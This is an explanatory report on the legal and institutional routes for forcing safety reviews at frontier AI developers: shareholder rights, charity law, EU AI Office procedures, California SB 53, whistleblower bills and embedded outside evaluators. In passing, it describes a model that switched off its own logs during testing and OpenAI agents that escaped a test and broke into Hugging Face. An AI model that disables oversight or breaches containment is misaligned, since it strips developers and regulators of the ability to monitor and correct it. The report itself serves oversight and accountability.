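| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | 10% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
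| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

The investment firm Arjuna Capital, which filed the three misinformation proposals, calculated that about 54% of Meta's independent shareholders and 46% of Alphabet's had voted for them. Independent support at both companies was therefore at least twice as high as at Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, although the official vote in favor was higher at Microsoft.

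None of the four companies seems to have produced a report because of these votes. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, but it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023. The proposals also had little to do with the kind of hazard the engineer found. The votes show that many investors will support more disclosure about AI, but they don't show how investors would vote on a safety review that might delay a profitable model.

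### $2 million or 2%: enforcing a public purpose

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have little duty to protect the public at the shareholders' expense. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its business harmed the wider economy, and therefore investors who own shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that company.

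Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. They can pool their holdings to reach the threshold, unlike shareholders making a proposal under Rule 14a-8. Section 367 sets no deadline for suing, but a Delaware court would probably start from the usual three-year limit.

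Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 greatly reduced the shareholding needed to bring such a suit. At the offer price of $83, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A small foundation or a few wealthy former employees could afford the $2 million stake.

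They would still probably lose, because the law protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A court could order directors to do the balancing if they had ignored the public purpose entirely, but would be unlikely to rule that they had given safety too little weight. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic, and none offers a useful precedent for a dispute over a dangerous AI model.

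A shareholder suit is more promising when directors didn't inform themselves before deciding. If Anthropic's board approved a release without asking about a known failure in testing, shareholders could challenge how the board reached its decision instead of asking a judge to assess the model.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes count in electing the other three. Class A shareholders have the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so a safety proposal that won 60% of their votes would get 29.9% of the total if the founders voted the Class F share against it. The founders also own roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares,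 going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so other shareholders control less than 49.9% of the vote.

If the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share votes in proportion to the other shareholders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A proposal with 60% support among them would then pass with 60%. A shareholder with a good argument may therefore do better to persuade some of the founders than to campaign among thousands of investors.

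The founders' control can also end. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share, International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. The Trust would still elect most of the board.

Employees other than the founders get a separate class of shares, Class E, which can vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, staff have a say in whether the Trust keeps its powers, but this doesn't let them put a safety concern to a vote.

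Someone who bought Anthropic shares in the public offering can't meet Rule 14a-8's shortest holding period until 19 November 2027, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

### What changes when a company goes public

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Until it lists, its investors depend mostly on Delaware law and private contracts. A large investor can negotiate for regular information or a right to approve certain corporate changes. OpenAI's contracts aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether any investor has negotiated a say over safety.

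| Right | OpenAI, while private | Anthropic, since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect formal board records | Any shareholder, unless she has waived the right | Any shareholder |
| Sue over failed oversight | Anyone who held shares at the time | Anyone who held shares at the time |
| Put a proposal in the proxy statement | None under Rule 14a-8 | $2,000 to $25,000 of voting shares, held for three years to one |
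| Sue over the public purpose | 2% of the shares, about $17 billion at an $852 billion valuation | $2 million of shares |

Employees who own shares can also use these rights. But private companies often ask staff to waive their inspection rights when they receive shares, so an engineer should read her share agreement before relying on section 220.

A company issuing a prospectus must describe its main risks and who controls it, and must normally file its important contracts too. If OpenAI issued one, it would probably have to include its unpublished contract with the nonprofit. That contract could show whether a release has to wait for the Safety and Security Committee's decision.

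People who buy shares in an offering can also sue for their losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement. They must sue within one year of when they discovered the error, or should have, and within three years of the offering. A company that falsely claimed in its prospectus that an independent team approved every model might have to compensate them, but the lawsuit wouldn't make it set up the team.

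### Why outsiders can't usually sue a charity

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is a charity and so has no shareholders. A charity exists to benefit the public, and no member of the public has a stronger claim to that benefit than any other. US states therefore usually leave enforcement to the attorney general, partly to protect charities from repeated lawsuits by people who dislike how they are run. Believing that OpenAI has abandoned its mission does not by itself give someone standing, the legal right to sue.

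California makes some exceptions. A charity's directors and officers can sue over a breach of its charitable trust, and so can someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. The Attorney General can also grant a private person "relator status", which allows them to sue in the state's name. A former employee with good evidence could apply, but the Attorney General can refuse.

Anyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. Petitioners don't need to own shares or collect a minimum number of signatures, and they can ask for remedies that no shareholder could obtain, including a court order to protect the charity's assets. But the attorney general doesn't have to investigate or reply by any deadline.

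### The petitions against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits and other groups asked the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain published a letter urging Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI replied that any change would strengthen the nonprofit and help the wider public benefit from AI.

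On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain wrote again that month, arguing that the new plan still left the nonprofit too weak. The attorneys general kept negotiating until they reached the October agreement.

This is the best example so far of people with no vote changing how a frontier developer is governed. It is hard to say how much the petitions achieved by themselves, because Jennings was already reviewing the restructuring and Musk was suing to stop it. The petitioners probably helped by giving the attorneys general detailed legal arguments and evidence of public support. The attorneys general also had leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring without a fight with two states. They would have much less leverage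 in responding to a complaint about one model's release.

During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the plan, including the small advocacy groups Encode and The Midas Project, for documents about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. They called the subpoenas intimidation.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

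Elon Musk had a better claim to standing than most critics because he had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. He wanted Altman removed, the restructuring reversed and up to $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta declined to join the case in April 2025, and his office said it didn't see how Musk's lawsuit served the public interest.

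Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk couldn't sue because he had given some of the money through intermediaries. The ruling was encouraging for other large donors, but it doesn't help people who gave nothing.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports. A related claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason, and an antitrust claim remained open. Musk said he would appeal.

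The verdict therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it set no rule about which donors have standing. It did show that when a company changes gradually, an outsider who waits for conclusive proof may miss the deadline to sue. Musk said he hadn't understood the full extent of the change until 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier.

California's Attorney General has ten years to bring a similar claim. Someone who has evidence against a charity but lacks standing or has run out of time to sue can still give that evidence to the state.

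## Taking a concern to a regulator

The engineer can also write to a government authority. Getting a review this way depends on whether the authority has to consider her letter and whether it can make the developer act. When a Swedish safety representative refers a dispute to Arbetsmiljöverket, the authority has both the duty and the power. Most authorities that accept concerns about AI have only one, and some have neither.

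### What the EU's AI Office can order

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act provides three main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
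- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

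An evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would be a safety review that management couldn't refuse. But the AI Office can choose whether to carry one out, and nobody outside the office can compel it to.

Some lawyers and the European Commission also disagree about how far the Act covers a model that the developer is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The engineer's model has switched off its logs but hasn't left its test environment, so if the official is right, the AI Office may have to wait until the launch.

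### How the scientific panel raises an alarm

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can at least make the AI Office decide whether to act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI developer. They include Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter.

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. To do so, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for that category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Frontier models are generally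 in the category already, so an alert about the engineer's model would have to show a concrete risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets different thresholds for different steps:

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | 1 | Nothing |
| Ask for a public hearing | 3 | Nothing, since the chair may decline |
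| Request a developer's documents | 20 (one third) | The AI Office decides within two weeks and gives reasons if it refuses |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (a majority of all members) | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act or close the alert |

A member can start work on an alert without anyone's permission but won't be paid for it, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A hearing could produce evidence, but the regulation doesn't require a developer to attend. The Commission must publish who took part, which would deter an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

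Getting documents is harder than the one-third threshold suggests. Only a rapporteur, a member officially in charge of a task, can request them, and the regulation doesn't guarantee a rapporteur to members preparing an alert on their own initiative. The rapporteur must show that they need the documents for the task and are asking for no more than necessary. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send to the developer.

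Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may then read what the developer sends. If the panel votes on an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members in favour will be relying on their colleagues' descriptions of the evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to reach when the evidence is technical and the developer disputes it.

### Absence and silence

An alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel's members, not just a majority of those who vote. If 42 of the 60 members vote, 22 would be a majority of the voters, but the alert still needs 31 votes, or 74% of those cast. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If only 30 members vote, the alert fails even if they all support it, so the rule also acts as a quorum of 31.

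Members who stay out of a vote because of a conflict of interest presumably also count among the 60. Resignations would probably lower the threshold, so 28 votes would be enough if five members left and nobody replaced them.

A silence procedure could make absent members count in favour of an alert instead of against it. Typically, the committee chair sends everyone a draft and a deadline, and anyone who hasn't objected by then counts as agreeing. If 12 members replied in favour of an alert and the other 48 ignored the email, the alert would fail in an ordinary vote but could pass by silence. In many EU bodies, however, a single objection ends the procedure and forces a discussion or a vote, so it speeds up unopposed decisions but does little for disputed ones.

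Under the regulation, the panel's rules are expected to cover silence procedures and set their details. The regulation doesn't specify whether members' silence can count toward the 31 votes needed for an alert, and a developer would have reason to challenge an alert that only 12 people had actively supported. The panel has to publish its rules, but they were not on the European Commission's page about the panel in early November 2026.

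The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research service, proposes these rules and must agree to them. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, therefore has a say in how easily the panel can send one.

### The two-week clock

The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks of receiving a complete one. It can ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel responds with that information, so a request on day 13 could apparently restart the two weeks.

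OpenAI's agreement with California has a similar rule, under which an incomplete notice doesn't start the 21-day period. That rule stops the company from rushing the regulator, but the regulator in the EU procedure can use its version to delay an unwelcome alert from its own experts. Limiting the office to one request for information would remove most of that risk and still let it ask a reasonable question.

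If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It may then do no more than send the developer a list of questions. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why, although it must give reasons for refusing a request for documents.

The developer may keep training, testing and selling the model throughout. Even if the panel issued an alert on the day the engineer found the problem, the AI Office's decision would not be due until the day of the launch. If the alert began with a request for documents, the process would take at least six weeks, assuming the AI Office used its full two weeks both times and the developer had two weeks to reply.

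### What the panel and the AI Office have done so far

There was no public sign by late November 2026 that the panel had issued a qualified alert. The Commission mentioned none in its reports on the panel's second regular meeting, held on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't mention one either, though the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke about the panel's work at that meeting on 18 November. The regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to announce an alert, so the panel may have issued one privately.

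Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it didn't appoint the panel until ten months into the year.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that on 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, as had several Chinese companies.

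The panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. In one of them, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 6 November, nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. The panel had helped write the questions, which covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

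So the panel got the AI Office to demand information, the first step an alert might have produced, without holding a vote. This worked because the AI Office already wanted the information. The formal procedure would matter more if the panel saw a danger and the AI Office preferred not to act against a company.

Some news reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), have described the requests as an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation or an order to restrict a model.

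Politics may affect how readily the AI Office uses its stronger powers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official said in July that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and campaigners urged it to act early. President Trump had just threatened the EU over a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law. Such pressure could make the office either more or less receptive to an alert from 31 scientists.

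### Other ways to reach the AI Office

Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds products on someone else's model, called a downstream provider, can file a complaint alleging that the model's developer has broken its duties under the Act. The company must identify the developer, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and explain why it thinks the developer broke them. It can complain without other customers joining. For example, a hospital software firm could file a complaint if it found its supplier's model disabling logs.

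Article 89 doesn't require the AI Office to investigate a complaint or to reply by a deadline. A downstream provider may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace. Its complaint has to allege a breach, so evidence that a model is dangerous isn't enough unless it suggests that the developer failed in a duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office's anonymous whistleblowing tool suits the engineer better. It is for people with a professional connection to a model's developer, including contractors, so the biologist could use it too. According to Help Net Security, a whistleblower can follow her report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without revealing who she is. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires national authorities to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Those deadlines don't appear to bind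 the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

Members of the public have much less recourse. The AI Office's general complaints tool isn't anonymous and excludes complaints about the duties of model developers, so someone with no connection to a developer would have to persuade a panel member, a downstream provider or a journalist to take up their concern.

### California's public reporting channel

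The public has a more direct route in California, where SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a critical safety incident. A report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The office must review reports from developers. It "may" review reports from the public, so it can leave them unread. SB 53 doesn't authorise it to order a safety review or hold back a model, even when it does review a public report.

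Developers must themselves report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The engineer's finding may qualify as a critical safety incident, but if she discovered it exactly two weeks before the launch, the company's report would not be due until the day after the launch.

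The biologist's finding almost certainly doesn't qualify. Except for deception by a model, the definition covers only harm that has already happened, and nobody has yet used the recipe she nearly obtained.

Employees can also report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who do so, even if they haven't used the company's internal channel first. This protection doesn't name the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency, but only about suspected violations of law. An engineer who wants to report a danger that doesn't break the law is therefore safer writing to the Attorney General than to the Office of Emergency Services.

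California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but it doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate or answer an employee's report.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would protect staff throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so staff can't rely on it yet.

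It covers more people than SB 53. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. The product engineer and the biologist would both be protected, as long as the biologist contracts directly with the developer. An employer couldn't use a non-disclosure agreement against someone who made a protected report. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that her report contributed to it. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

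Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill of that name but identify several gaps. The bill wouldn't protect evaluators who test models under an unpaid partnership between their organisation and the developer. It covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, so an engineer reporting that her company had broken its safety framework under SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection. The bill also doesn't specify whether lost pay includes shares that an employee hasn't yet earned. According to self-reported figures, engineers at Anthropic receive roughly half their pay in equity.

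The most serious problem is the bill's definition of a reportable danger. It protects a report that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, but not a report only that the danger exists. Gitau and colleagues argue that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that an employer could cite almost any reply as appropriate. Even a form letter from Compliance might then weaken her protection. The wording could also penalise an engineer who goes straight to a regulator, because the company could argue that it never had a chance to respond. They recommend deleting that wording.

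None of the many proposed amendments would require the authority that receives a report to act on it. The bill is about retaliation, so an engineer who reports a concern might keep her job and still see the model released on schedule.

### Which authorities have to act

| Route | Who can use it | Must the authority consider it? | Can the authority compel the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert to the AI Office | 31 of the panel's 60 members | Yes, within two weeks of a complete alert | Yes |
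| Article 89 complaint | A company that builds on the model | No deadline or stated duty | Yes |
| AI Office whistleblowing tool | Staff, contractors and others with a professional connection | No published deadline | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | Only if the report comes from a developer | No |
| California's Attorney General | Anyone, with SB 53 protection for covered employees | No | It can sue for breaches of SB 53 |
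| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees, former employees and contractors | No | The bill adds no such power |

Only the first of these routes has both a deadline and the power to compel a developer, and no employee can use it directly. An employee could try to interest a panel member in her concern, since the Commission publishes the members' names. But EU law might not protect her if she tells an individual expert, so the AI Office's tool is safer.

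American workplace safety law is a better model. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employee can ask the Labor Department in writing to inspect an imminent danger or a breach of safety standards that threatens physical harm. If the department finds reasonable grounds, it must inspect as soon as practicable. If it finds none, it must tell the employee so in writing. Like Sweden's law, this one protects workers, not the public, but a legislature could copy the duty to inspect into an AI law in a few sentences. The regulator would also need staff who could inspect an AI model.

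### Whether to try the company first

Some people think an employee should have to raise a concern internally before going to a regulator. The company can usually fix a problem faster than anyone else. Its engineers have the model, the logs and the context, and could repeat a test overnight, while the AI Office might take two weeks to decide whether to request the logs. Many concerns are misunderstandings that a colleague can clear up in an hour. If every concern went to the regulator, its few technical staff would have less time for the serious ones, and each report would expose confidential details of a model to more people.

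An internal report can also strengthen a later report to a regulator. If the engineer can show that she told Compliance about the hazard on 3 March and got no answer, the regulator has evidence about both the hazard and the company's handling of it.

But going to the company first warns the people she is complaining about. They may work out who she is, rewrite a test report or bring the launch forward. Reporting directly also helps regulators see patterns. Virkkunen said developers had reported incidents to the Commission but that it still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An employee who does know would be useful to such a regulator, even if her company means well.

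There is little evidence on whether AI developers make safer decisions when people raise concerns internally first or go straight to a regulator, because the regulators' channels are new and reports to them are mostly confidential. Experience in finance shows mainly that people need protection on both routes. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had reported his concerns only to senior management before his employer fired him, so the ban didn't protect him. Such a rule pushes careful employees to report to the regulator first, even when their managers would have listened.

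The SEC's reward programme handles the choice between internal and external reporting more sensibly. Someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of her internal report, so she doesn't lose her place to a colleague who went straight to the agency. The EU's directive similarly requires governments to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but it also lets her go straight to an authority.

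Gitau and colleagues would require employees to try the proper channels first only if they want to go public. They would protect an employee who goes to the press after those channels have failed to act within a reasonable time. They would also protect one who reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or that using the channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. Like the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, the proposal does not set a deadline in days.

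If a model is due out in two weeks, the engineer has good reason to file with the company and the regulator on the same day. The company might fix the problem at once, and if it didn't, the regulator would already have her account. If she had to wait for OpenAI's Compliance team to finish reviewing her concern first, she might not reach the regulator until after the launch, because OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for that team.

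## Independent evaluators and auditors inside the company

Few regulators employ people who could test a frontier model. Some outside organisations do, and in 2026 developers began letting their staff work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, including to internal systems, staff and documents. An evaluator with that access might notice the missing logs in the example before the engineer reported them.

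Other industries have had outside inspectors on site for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. These inspectors have a legal right to be there and their agencies can order changes, whereas an AI evaluator is there because the company invited her. Managers can read her findings and carry on as before unless a contract or a law requires them to act.

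### The pilots of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The arrangement was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings and fixed one bug in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report doesn't describe any procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to act on a finding.

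After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. They originally had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They needed the extra visits to clarify questions and address gaps in earlier versions of their report. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data, so they relied on records OpenAI selected, although they could ask for more.

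One researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

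In each case the developer had to agree to the timing, the access and the terms of publication, so the evaluators couldn't compel a review. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may invite evaluators when it expects a good result rather than when scrutiny is most needed. The Hugging Face investigation slightly weakens this concern, because OpenAI let outsiders in after an embarrassing failure. But the investigators would have had to stop after two days if OpenAI had not renewed the invitation.

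A contract could give the evaluator more control over timing by listing events that should trigger a review, such as a serious incident or the failure of a safeguard. But many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the evaluator would rely on managers to report them. Evaluators could also make unannounced visits, as inspectors of food and drug factories do. These are harder to arrange at an AI developer, which may have to vet the visitors, supervise them and perhaps pause a large training run. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent team, which wouldn't need a new invitation each time something went wrong.

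### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact information for reasons such as security, legal privilege or commercial secrecy, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

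On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR had started work under this arrangement (*An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

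Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes pilots with a separate scope for each organisation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

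| Assessment | Team and length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Two people, three weeks | Summary only; the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
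| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Redactions of confidential material, whose effect Apollo may explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. OpenAI told reporters that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair point about a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's starting point was so much lower than Anthropic's.

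The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for someone like the engineer. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but under these rules an engineer can't tell Apollo about the logs without her managers finding out.

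Even if an OpenAI employee speaks to Apollo, Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps office gossip out of public reports. But Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so OpenAI can't completely hide a refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

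At Anthropic, the engineer could talk to METR as she would to a colleague, but California's SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her for doing so, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

### Who has to act on a finding

Access and publication rights determine what evaluators may see and what they may tell the public, but they don't oblige the developer to fix anything. Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements for passing on a serious finding, ranging from no formal procedure to a report to the government.

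Without a formal procedure, evaluators give their findings to the company, which decides what to do through its ordinary processes. The first Anthropic pilot seems to have worked this way. A voluntary assessment is easier to arrange on these terms because the developer has to do little, and a willing company can act within a day. But a serious finding may never reach anyone senior, and the evaluators have nowhere to take it if the team responsible for the problem dismisses it.

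A company can instead name a senior employee who must review each finding and oversee the response. At Anthropic, the obvious choice is the Responsible Scaling Officer. This costs little and takes the decision away from the team whose work the evaluators have criticised. But the employee still works for the chief executive, and may play down a finding that would delay a launch or lack the authority to insist on a delay.

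If the official doesn't act, the evaluators could go to a body that oversees management, such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is the only one of these that can't stop a release, so at Anthropic a finding would have to reach the board to stop one. Someone also has to define which findings are serious enough to send to these bodies, which Charnock and colleagues leave open.

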